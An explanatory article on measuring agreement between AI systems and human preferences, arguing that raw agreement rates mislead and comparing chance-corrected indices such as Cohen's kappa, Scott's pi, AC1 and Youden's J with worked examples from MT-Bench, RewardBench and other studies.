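# Why raw agreement rates mislead when measuring whether an AI shares human preferences

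## What does an agreement rate count, and what is it taken to show?

An agreement rate is the share of questions on which two parties give the same answer. To measure agreement between a model and people, developers and testers of AI systems put the same questions to both, count the matches and report a percentage. This figure is also called raw agreement, percent agreement or exact match. It is probably so common because anyone can understand it and it works for any question with a fixed set of answers.

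Many developers treat a high agreement rate as evidence that the model shares people's preferences. A preference is a person's or model's ranking of options or outcomes. Observers infer this ranking from answers because they can't see it directly.

### How people's preferences become data

Most of the data are comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt (the user's typed request) and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, describes the variants. Some forms offer five grades, from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and others offer eight grades with no tie. Developers commonly reduce the grades to a win or loss before training. Other forms ask the person to rate a single response, either from 1 to 5 or with a thumbs up or down. In surveys, a person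 answers a question with fixed options, such as whether an action is morally wrong, and the model answers the same question.

A comparison records a relative judgment. Lambert notes that the chosen response may itself be wrong, only less so than the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model names Jacob Zuma, a former president. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check recent sources. The user preferred the second answer. Most people who knew the current president would presumably have done the same, so the choice reveals little about what this user wants from a chatbot beyond a preference for the correct answer.

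Two kinds of system make use of such data. A reward model learns from human comparisons to give any response a numerical score. In the most common design, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that a person picks response i over response j depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Developers can then train a chatbot to produce responses that score highly. To test a reward model, researchers take comparisons with known human choices and count how often the chosen response gets the higher score. Researchers usually call this agreement rate "accuracy".

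An LLM judge is a large language model that rates or compares responses in place of a person, usually by following written instructions. Automated judges have spread because human judgment is slow. On OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work tasks, experts needed over an hour on average to grade one comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the medical literature, found 7 eligible studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. A judge can fairly replace people only if it judges roughly as they would, and the usual check is again to count matches. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that the established tests of LLM judges, including MT-Bench, use raw agreement as their headline metric.

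### What counts as an item, and as a match

An item is one question, or one pair of responses, on which both parties give an answer. With n items, the agreement rate is

$$A = \frac{\text{number of items with the same answer}}{n}$$

Before doing this division, an evaluator has to decide what counts as an item. If a participant ranks four responses from best to worst, the evaluator can count each of the six pairs as an item or require the whole order to match. Evaluators also exclude some items. Norman and colleagues leave out comparisons that the human called a tie. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, leave out items for which their annotators gave no usable majority answer. Both rules are reasonable, and both tend to remove items on which people had no clear answer to match.

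The evaluator also decides whom the model has to match. In one medical study that Li and colleagues reviewed, an LLM judge's agreement rate was 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert, but 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

The base rate of an answer is how often it occurs across all items. A consensus item is one that nearly all people answer the same way, and a contested item is one on which they disagree.

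*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, consists almost entirely of consensus items. Three experts checked each piece of work against a list of criteria, such as whether a computed value was right, and were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria. The base rate of "pass", by majority verdict, was 65.8%.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) offers examples of contested items. It is a dataset in which about 1,000 participants described what they wanted from a chatbot on value-laden prompts. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria called for a reply without moral or religious commentary, while others called for one that points out patriarchal power dynamics or explains the Islamic context. The researchers turned the criteria for each prompt into a score for replies and checked the scores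 against people's choices. Participants preferred the higher-scored reply only a little over 60% of the time.

Agreement rates from different tests are hard to compare because each test has its own mix of items. DeepMind's automated grader in Singh and colleagues agreed with human experts on 96.2% of criteria, while OpenAI's in *GDPval* agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons. Much of that gap plausibly comes from the questions, since the experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time in the first test and 71% in the second. The graders may well differ in quality too, because a year of progress separates them.

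### From matching answers to sharing preferences

An agreement rate is the percentage of items on which a model gives the same answer as people, and it is taken to show that the model shares their preferences. Machidon and colleagues, who reject this inference, describe agreement with human judgments as a "common proxy" for alignment, the fit between a system's behaviour and what people want from it.

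OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for example, studied public opinion on the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each one. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time, and OpenAI wrote in the announcement's summary that they "largely agree with the Spec".

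Here the agreement rate supports a claim about a document, with a model standing in for the document, so the chain is longer than usual. The last link is the ordinary one, from matching rankings to shared views about how a chatbot should behave. It rests on three assumptions:

- The items represent the cases that matter. A high rate on one set of questions is informative about other situations only if those situations resemble the questions.
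- A match is hard to get without shared preferences. If a party with quite different preferences, or with none, would have produced most of the same answers, the matches are weak evidence.
- Every item counts equally. The rate adds up matches, and a mismatch on a grave question costs exactly as much as one on a trivial question.

OpenAI's study gives some reason to doubt all of them. The company chose prompts about situations where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion, and it lists this choice's effect on the feedback among the study's limitations. An evaluator seeking a high agreement rate would be unlikely to pick such prompts, so the selection may have lowered the rate. But the 80% describes only those prompts, so it can't show how often people would agree with the Spec across everything users ask.

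The ranker's training is a problem for the second assumption. OpenAI acknowledges that the underlying model had already trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. Some of the matches may therefore come from that training and would have appeared even under a rather different Spec.

The prompts varied widely in what was at stake. One user wanted to adopt a child using forged documents and bribes, while another asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. A plain count of matches treats a disagreement over either prompt the same.

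OpenAI also broke the results down by section of the Spec. It found high agreement on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This breakdown is more informative than the 80% average. OpenAI also used the disagreements to revise the Spec.

### The agreement rate as a weighted average

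Sort the items into kinds, and let kind k contain $n_k$ items, of which $m_k$ are matches. Then

$$A = \frac{\sum_k m_k}{n} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \cdot \frac{m_k}{n_k} = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of items that are of kind k and $a_k$ is the agreement rate on that kind. The weights add up to 1, so A always lies somewhere between the lowest and the highest $a_k$. Where it lies depends on the weights, and the evaluator sets those by choosing the questions. Only the $a_k$ concern the model.

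Machidon and colleagues drew 500 items from an existing dataset of moral questions, 100 from each of five domains, and compared several models' answers with the majority answer of human annotators. Annotators judge whether a person's excuse for not fulfilling a duty is reasonable in the deontology items, and whether a person's expectation of a certain treatment is reasonable in the justice items. The upper part of the table gives the published agreement rates for two of the models. The last two rows recompute A with other weights to show how much the choice of weights can change it.

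| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense morality | 0.910 | 0.940 |
| Deontology | 0.939 | 0.888 |
| Justice | 0.820 | 0.880 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.919 | 0.879 |
| Virtue | 0.860 | 0.850 |
| A as published (nearly equal weights) | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| A with 60% justice, 10% each for the rest | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| A with 60% deontology, 10% each for the rest | 0.914 | 0.888 |

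With equal weights, the two models are level. Without any change in either model's answers, a test made up mostly of justice questions puts Gemini ahead by about three points, and one made up mostly of deontology questions puts Claude ahead by nearly as much.

Models with similar overall scores can also perform very differently across domains. In the same study, two smaller models, Gemma 12B and GaMS 12B, scored 0.785 and 0.799 overall. GaMS scored between 0.76 and 0.85 in every domain. Gemma scored 0.91 on commonsense morality but only 0.505 on utilitarianism, where the task is to say which of two options is better and random guessing would score about 0.5.

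Sometimes evaluators set the weights openly. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, averages five categories but gives one of them half weight because its data are noisy and its tasks poorly defined. One model on its leaderboard scored 97.8 on ordinary chat, 50.7 on hard chat, 86.7 on safety, 73.9 on reasoning and 74.3 on the half-weight category. Dividing the weighted sum by 4.5 gives the published score of 76.9. Full weight for the last category would have given 76.7, so the choice hardly mattered here. The equal weight on hard chat mattered much more, since 50.7 is barely above the 50 expected from random guessing. *RewardBench 2* (2025) takes an unweighted average over six domains. This is also a choice of weights, because each domain counts for one sixth of the score regardless of how many prompts it contains or how often users make that kind of request.

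More often the weights follow from decisions about which items to keep. For their comparison with human experts, Singh and colleagues used only criteria rated 3 to 5 for importance on a five-point scale. Criteria rated 1 or 2 make up almost 48% of the full benchmark but had zero weight in the agreement study. The researchers also trimmed redundant checks that strong work passed, to keep a balance between passes and failures. They sensibly wanted to focus expert time on substance, and they caution that the 96.2% agreement rate may not apply exactly to minor formatting checks. The abstract omits this caution but gives a chance-corrected figure beside the 96.2%.

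The split into $w_k$ and $a_k$ depends on how finely the questions are divided into categories. There are many kinds of justice questions, and the 0.820 in the table is a weighted average over them, with weights set by the choice of those 100 items. Reporting agreement by category therefore reduces the influence of the question list but doesn't remove it.

The difficulty predates AI. Scholars of international relations have long used how often two states vote alike in the United Nations General Assembly to infer shared foreign policy preferences, and have built similarity indices to do so. The cases are comparable because in both, two parties answer a list of questions that were not randomly sampled.

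## How much agreement appears when no preference is shared?

Two parties can match on most items without sharing any preference if one answer is common enough. In an invented example, people review 1,000 chatbot replies and reject 50. A permissive model that accepts every reply agrees with people on 950, or 95%. A selective model also rejects 50 replies, including 30 that people rejected. It accepts the other 20 that people rejected and rejects 20 that people accepted, so it agrees with people on 960, or 96%. The selective model scores only one percentage point higher, although the permissive one gives no sign of disliking anything that people dislike.

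### Expected agreement

To see how much a raw rate is worth, statisticians compare it with the rate that two unrelated parties would reach. Let $p_i$ be the share of items on which people give answer i, and $q_i$ the share on which the model does. The parties are unrelated if knowing people's answer to an item is no help in predicting the model's answer to it. In that case the probability that both give answer i is the product $p_i q_i$. Adding up these products over all possible answers gives the expected agreement:

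$$p_e = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

*Beyond kappa*, a paper on agreement between diagnosticians, describes the aim as measuring how far the observed pairs of answers are from those expected if each diagnostician answered independently.

Suppose a model rejects 50 of the 1,000 replies at random. On average, only 2.5 of those are replies that people also rejected, yet the model agrees with people 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905). The same calculation for the permissive model gives 95% (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95), the rate it achieved. A model that ignores the replies therefore agrees most often by always giving the common answer.

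Expected agreement also depends on the number of options. It is 0.50 with two equally common answers and 0.20 with five. An agreement rate of 0.70 is therefore mediocre with two such answers and quite good with five. On the rejection task, it would be far below the rate for random rejection.

### Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, turns this comparison into a score. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement, which is the raw rate. The parties exceed the expected rate by $p_o - p_e$. The most they could exceed it by is $1 - p_e$, because no agreement rate can pass 1. Kappa is the share of that possible excess which the parties actually reached:

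$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected of unrelated parties, and a negative value means less than that. The selective model gets (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. The permissive model gets 0. Any party that gives the same answer to every item gets exactly 0, because its observed and expected agreement both equal the other party's base rate for that answer. (If both parties do this, the formula divides zero by zero.)

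Researchers often describe these values in words. On the scale Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.58 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended the scale as a practical guide.

William Scott had published a similar index, Scott's pi, in 1955. It has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement, which uses the average of the parties' base rates:

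$$p_e = \sum_i \left(\frac{p_i + q_i}{2}\right)^2$$

Cohen's formula uses each party's own rate of saying yes or no and measures whether the parties agree more than those rates predict. Scott's assumes that both parties have the same underlying rates, so any difference between their rates counts as disagreement. The selective model rejects as many replies as people do, so its pi is also 0.58. The permissive model's pi is −0.03 because it never rejects a reply, while people reject 5% of them.

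Scott's assumption seems to fit a claim about shared preferences better. A model that rejects far more replies than people do has different standards, and there is little reason to excuse the difference. The choice seldom matters much in practice, because the indices have similar values whenever the base rates are similar.

### The kappa paradox

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti, writing under the title *High agreement but low kappa*, drew attention to cases where kappa seems to behave badly. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, revisit their argument with tables for two raters who each classify 100 items. In two of these tables the raters agree on 85 items:

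| Table | Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | $p_o$ | $p_e$ | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Lopsided | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

In the lopsided table, rater A says yes to 90 of the 100 items and rater B to 85, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. That leaves little room for the raters to do better than chance. Although they disagree on 15 items in each table, kappa is less than half as large in the lopsided one.

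Feinstein and Cicchetti also objected that kappa can be higher when raters have different base rates. Shankar and Bangdiwala give two tables, each with 60% agreement on 100 items. When one rater says yes to 60 items and the other to 70, kappa is 0.13. When they say yes to 60 and 30, kappa rises to 0.26, because raters whose base rates differ this much would agree less often by chance. Scott's pi gives 0.12 and 0.19 for the same tables, so the effect is smaller but still present.

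Many AI researchers now treat a low kappa on lopsided data as a fault of the index. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of LLM judges, leaves kappa out of its main results because its validation sets contain mostly one answer by design. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), which compares human and LLM judgments of search results, uses a different index as its main measure on the grounds that kappa "collapses under class imbalance". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa. In some of its settings, the judges almost always answer "no" when asked whether a reply is a refusal.

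Critics of kappa usually offer one of two replacements. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, sets the expected agreement for yes-or-no questions at one half, whatever the base rates:

$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{p_o - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2p_o - 1$$

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) depends only on the observed agreement, as *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) points out. It is therefore the raw rate on another scale, so it ranks models in the same order as the raw rate. S, an index of foreign policy similarity, is also a rescaled raw rate when states can only vote yes or no.

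The other replacement is AC1, which Kilem Gwet introduced in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet calls it a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa. AC1 keeps kappa's form but changes the expected agreement. With two possible answers, and with q as the average of the two parties' base rates for one of them, it is

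$$p_e = 2q(1-q)$$

Gwet's expected agreement is exactly the rate at which Scott's pi would expect the parties to disagree. As one answer becomes more common, Scott's expected agreement climbs towards 1 while Gwet's falls towards 0. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that Gwet's never rises above 0.5. The intuition is that raters who both approve an obviously good reply seldom do so by luck, so an index shouldn't discount most of their matches. Gwet's index, AC1, therefore stays close to the raw rate on lopsided data, giving 0.70 for the balanced table and 0.81 for the lopsided one.

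Here are the values for the invented example of the 1,000 replies:

| Index | Permissive model | Selective model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Scott's pi | −0.03 | 0.58 |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AC1 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

PABAK and AC1 avoid the paradox, but they also give a near-perfect score to a model that accepts everything. Defenders of kappa conclude that the raw rate, not kappa, was misleading. One of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables supports them. Both raters say yes to 90 items, each alone says no to 5, and they never both say no to the same item. Kappa is −0.05, while AC1 is 0.89. Shankar and Bangdiwala, however, recommend the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala invented and which gives 0.895. Because the raters never agree on a failure, an evaluator who wants to know whether they recognise the same failures would learn nothing from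 a score of 0.89.

Some low kappas that researchers dismiss as paradoxes look like real warnings. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) tests a system that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments. Two annotators gave the same mark for the form of the summaries 78.6% of the time, and their marks never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. The paper calls this a textbook case of the paradox and prefers a statistic related to AC1. But the figures fit a pattern in which the annotators used only two neighbouring marks and never both gave the lower one to the same summary. If so, they agreed that most summaries were good but did not agree on which ones were worse.

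*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 on some subsets where one annotator chose the common label every time. That annotator is in the same position as the permissive model. The common label may have been correct for every item, or the annotator may have stopped paying attention, and AC1 would be high either way.

So the choice of index depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. The raw rate and AC1 both support the claim that two careful raters seldom contradict each other. To claim that a model shares people's preferences, the evaluator has to rule out the possibility that it ignores the items, and kappa and pi are much better suited to that.

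Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately. Agreement on each answer is twice the number of items on which both parties gave it, divided by the total number of times the two parties gave it. In the lopsided table, agreement is 0.91 on "yes" and 0.40 on "no". In the invented example, the models score almost the same on acceptances, at 0.97 and 0.98, but on rejections the permissive model scores 0 and the selective model 0.60. These pairs are easy to interpret and don't depend on any theory of chance agreement.

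### When the sample has too few informative items

A low kappa is weak evidence when it rests on a handful of items. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) compared three LLM judges with human annotators on chatbot answers to harmful requests, including on whether each answer refused the request. For refusal, on 25 answers from a model with only a generic instruction, all three judges matched one of the annotators on 24 (96%). Yet kappa was 0.00 for Mistral Large 3 and 0.65 for both GLM 4.7 and Qwen 3.5.

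Only one set of counts produces these figures. The annotator found one answer that was not a refusal. Mistral classified all 25 answers as refusals and so missed it. GLM and Qwen both caught it, but each also classified one genuine refusal as a failure. The judges are therefore real counterparts of the permissive and selective models, except that the whole gap between 0.00 and 0.65 comes from one answer.

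Barmina and colleagues also had the judges rate 25 answers written under a more detailed instruction. All three judges matched the annotator on every answer, and the combined figures imply that this batch contained one more failure to refuse. Over all 50 answers, Mistral's kappa is 0.66 and the other judges' is 0.79. Mistral's only mistake counts in both calculations, but its kappa rose from zero to "substantial" because the larger sample included a failure that it labelled correctly.

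*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a similar case outside AI. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%), 52 on "yes" and one on "no", and kappa was 0.18. In the paper's rearranged version of the data, with 27 matches on "yes", 26 on "no" and the same seven disagreements, kappa was 0.77. If one of the original disagreements had been a shared "no", kappa would have about doubled.

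A test on such a sample can't show whether the parties agree on the rare answer. A larger sample could, but only if it contained more rare answers. If the lopsided table described 10,000 items in the same proportions, kappa would still be 0.32, but it would be based on 500 items that both raters rejected and 1,500 on which they differed. That low kappa would be solid evidence that the raters apply different standards.

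### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, propose a different measure for choosing LLM judges. The judge reads replies from several models, and evaluators use its verdicts to compare how often each model does something, such as breaking a safety rule. To choose a judge, evaluators test candidates on replies with trusted labels.

A judge's sensitivity is the share of actual violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, combines the same quantities:

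$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

J is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two measures always rank judges in the same order. Neither changes with the share of violations in the test set, provided the judge's error rates on each kind of reply stay the same.

Collot and colleagues derive J from the task itself. If a model's true violation rate is x, the judge will report a rate of

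$$y = \text{sensitivity} \cdot x + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - x)$$

because it flags some violations correctly and some acceptable replies by mistake. Between two models whose true rates differ by $\Delta x$, the reported difference is therefore $J \cdot \Delta x$. A judge with a J of 0.5 reports half the true gap, on average.

In the invented example, with people's verdicts as the trusted labels, the permissive model has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50 and its J is 0. The selective model rejects 60% of what people reject and accepts 97.9% of what they accept, for a balanced accuracy of 0.79 and a J of 0.58. Its J equals its kappa, as always happens when the model and the people reject at the same rate.

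The measures diverge when rejections become rarer. If the selective model judges another 1,000 replies, of which people reject only 10, and its error rates stay the same, it catches 6 of the 10 and rejects about 21 replies that people accept. Its raw agreement rises to 97.5%, its kappa falls to 0.31 and its J stays at 0.58. J is the better guide to the model's ability to tell the two kinds of reply apart, which hasn't changed. But the fall in kappa also reflects a real change, since most of the replies the model rejects are now ones that people accept.

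Collot and colleagues reject kappa as a way to choose judges, partly because of this dependence on base rates. They also argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known. That argument is weaker for preferences, because a person's answer is usually an opinion that others might not share.

In one of their examples, the choice of measure changes which of two judges scores higher. The judges classify 1,000 labelled replies, of which 8.3% are violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and passes 85% of the acceptable replies, while judge B catches 57% and passes 92%. B has the higher raw accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). Kappa, recomputed from the published counts, is also higher for B (0.42 to 0.38). If two models had true violation rates of 5% and 15%, the measured gap between them would be about 6 points with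 judge A and about 5 with judge B.

However, a larger reported gap is not always easier to detect. In another example from Collot and colleagues, 20% of replies are violations. Judge A catches 25% of them and wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable replies, while judge B catches 20% and wrongly flags none. They call A the better judge because its J is 0.225 against 0.20. But A's false alarms add random noise to the rates it reports. By a rough calculation, for models with violation rates near 20%, the noise is about 30% higher with A than with B, while the reported gap is only 12.5% larger. On a benchmark of limited size, B would more reliably identify which model breaks the rule more often.

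Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each of which ranked five models. In 75.2% of cases, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked the models best, compared with 67.5% for raw accuracy. This is good evidence against raw accuracy, though the size of the advantage may not carry over to real judges. The simulation drew each judge's error rates at random from between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than guessing. It also didn't test kappa, so the case against kappa is supported only by argument.

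J has two limits for preference data. Its derivation assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate for every model it assesses, which fails if the judge favours replies from its own family of models. The proposal also concerns judges that rate one reply at a time. When a judge chooses between two replies, Collot and colleagues consider ordinary accuracy suitable, because each position in the pair wins about half the time.

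### Agreement and kappa in healthcare studies

In the healthcare review by Li and colleagues, the median agreement rate between LLM judges and experts was 0.83 across 13 studies, with a range of 0.66 to 0.96. The lowest figure comes from a task with four possible labels. If these were equally common, expected agreement would be 0.25 and kappa about 0.55. On evenly split yes-or-no questions, the same 0.66 would mean a kappa of only 0.32. Ranking the 13 studies by raw agreement is therefore a poor guide to which judges were closest to the experts.

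In the 10 studies that reported kappa, the median was 0.78 and the range was 0.59 to 0.88. The five-point gap between the median kappa and the median raw agreement rate doesn't measure how much agreement is due to chance, because the two medians come from different sets of studies. When yes-or-no answers are evenly split, a raw rate of 0.83 corresponds to a kappa of 0.66, and a kappa of 0.78 requires a raw rate of 0.89.

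Li and colleagues cite one dataset as evidence that correcting for base rates can lower a score substantially "when one rating category dominates". The data come from *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well language models explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients. A nurse and a physician compared pairs of outputs for 49 cases. An LLM judge agreed with their choices 79.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.591.

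These two numbers are enough to recover the expected agreement. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.796 - 0.591}{1 - 0.591} \approx 0.50$$

This is what two evenly used answers would produce, so neither answer appears to dominate. Kappa is lower than the raw rate here simply because a coin toss would have matched the experts half the time.

The clinicians' agreement with each other is a more useful comparison. They made the same choice in 42 of the 49 cases (85.7%), with a kappa of 0.715, and the expected agreement is again about 0.50. The judge's percentage corresponds to 39 of the 49 cases.

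## How much does the choice of questions decide the score?

Changing the mix of moral questions put Claude or Gemini ahead by only about three points. The effect is larger when two models differ more from one kind of question to another. In an invented example, a test contains practical questions, such as how to word a complaint, and value conflicts, such as whether to report a friend's tax fraud. Model A matches people more often on the practical questions and model B on the value conflicts:

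| | Practical questions | Value conflicts | Test with 80% practical | Test with 30% practical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 84% | 69% |
| Model B | 80% | 75% | 79% | 76.5% |

If w is the share of practical questions, A gains 10w points over B on those and loses 15(1 − w) points on the value conflicts, so A leads when w is above 0.6. At w = 0.6, both models score 78%.

A reversal like this is possible only if each model does better than the other on some kind of question, and real models often do. On *RewardBench*, SOLAR 10.7B scored 81.6 on ordinary chat and 68.6 on hard chat, while the Mistral 7B-based model discussed earlier scored 97.8 and 50.7. If ordinary chat made up 80% of the test and hard chat the rest, the Mistral model would lead by 88 to 79. With 30% ordinary chat, SOLAR would lead by 73 to 65. The models tie when ordinary chat makes up about 52% of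 the test, so even an equal weighting of the two categories is close to the point where the ranking flips.

### Ties in MT-Bench

Evaluators also change the mix when they leave questions out. One example is MT-Bench, which Norman and colleagues call the most widely used benchmark for LLM judges. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and collected answers from six chatbots. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and picked the better one or declared a tie, producing about 3,000 votes.

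LLM judges compared the same answers. Because these judges often favour whichever answer comes first, the researchers asked for each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. The abstract reports that strong judges such as GPT-4 reach over 80% agreement with people, the same level that people reach with each other. The figures behind this are 85% for GPT-4 and 81% for people, and both leave out ties. Here are the results for the first question of each pair, with the number of votes in brackets:

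| Parties compared | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Votes left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 comparing two answers, and people | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) | 36% |
| GPT-4 scoring each answer separately, and people | 60% (1,280) | 85% (739) | 42% |
| Claude comparing two answers, and people | 54% (1,341) | 85% (648) | 52% |
| Two people | 63% (721) | 81% (479) | 34% |

For GPT-4 in the first row, leaving out ties removes 484 of the 1,343 votes. The published percentages work out to about 886 matches among all the votes and about 730 among the 859 that remain. So only about 156 of the excluded votes, or roughly a third, were matches.

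Leaving out ties also raises the agreement rate expected from guessing, from 33% to 50%. This explains only part of the rise in GPT-4's score, which still goes up from 0.49 to 0.70 when corrected for guessing.

The three LLM judges have quite different agreement rates when ties are included and the same rate when they are excluded. This is probably because excluding ties removes the questions on which a judge gives no clear verdict. In a separate check on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time and Claude only 24% of the time. Each contradiction counts as a tie, so the 85% figure excludes it. A judge with many ties can therefore score as well as a better one because it is tested on fewer and easier comparisons. Zheng and colleagues noticed this on a second dataset, Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 gave many more clear verdicts than the other judges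 at a similar agreement rate.

Ties also affect the comparison with people. On the follow-up questions, with ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 67% of the time. Without ties, GPT-4 moves slightly ahead, at 85% to 82%. These gaps are small enough to be mostly noise. The comparison also slightly favors GPT-4, for a reason given in the paper's appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A matches two of the three people.

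The instructions also influenced the number of ties. On the voting page, people were asked to use the tie button sparingly and could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident. Both rules probably affected close comparisons most.

Researchers still follow the MT-Bench convention. In *MindTailor* (2026), which tests a system for emotional support, three pairs of LLM judges agreed 66%, 71% and 76% of the time with ties included, and 82%, 86% and 91% with ties excluded. Excluding ties raised agreement by about 15 points for each pair and didn't change their order.

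Dropping ties matters more because they are concentrated in hard comparisons rather than spread at random. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of search results, had judges compare two passages in both orders and counted contradictory answers as ties. Tie rates ranged from about 24% to over 45%, and were higher when the two passages were closer in quality. The judges seldom preferred the worse passage outright. When they erred, they mostly failed to tell the two apart, and an agreement rate that excludes ties doesn't count those failures.

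Whether to count ties depends on what the score is meant to show. A person who sees no difference between two answers has expressed a view, and a judge that picks a winner anyway doesn't share it. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep ties for this reason in *LLMAdBench*, their study of where people prefer to see adverts in chatbot replies. But they also warn that two judges who both declare many ties can reach a high raw agreement rate without agreeing much on particular items.

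For some purposes, ties hardly matter. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) uses judges' verdicts to rank chatbots and counts a tie as half a win for each side. Removing the ties left the ranking largely unchanged, but this doesn't show how often a judge agrees with people.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison of LLM judges across benchmarks so far. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 judges from nine providers, and collected about 541,000 judgments. The three benchmarks differ in what they ask:

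- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with votes from people.
- *JudgeBench* (2024) has 350 items on mathematics, coding and other subjects, with labels for which response is correct.
- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response.

The researchers had to shuffle the RewardBench pairs because the standard set-up for this kind of test puts every chosen response first. Without shuffling, a judge that always picked the first response would have matched every label.

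They ranked the judges on each benchmark by kappa. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and close to last on JudgeBench. The abstract gives this fall as 14 places and the text as 15. The published kappas put Llama 20th on JudgeBench, so 15 is right. MiniMax M2.7 moved the other way, from 17th to 5th, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 3rd to 13th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on every benchmark. (The paper adds Claude Opus 4.6, but its own table has that model 4th on RewardBench.)

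These shifts exaggerate how much the judges' performance differs between benchmarks, because the MT-Bench scores are close together. The judges in 7th to 17th place have kappas between 0.430 and 0.457. By a rough calculation, the sampling error on each kappa is about 0.016, so much of the order among those eleven judges could be noise. Llama's kappa is only 0.035 higher than the 17th-place judge's.

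Llama matched 66% of the labels on JudgeBench, against 96% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the two were within a point of each other on MT-Bench. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer, so Llama's low score is good evidence that it struggles to check mathematics and code, but weak evidence about whether it shares people's preferences.

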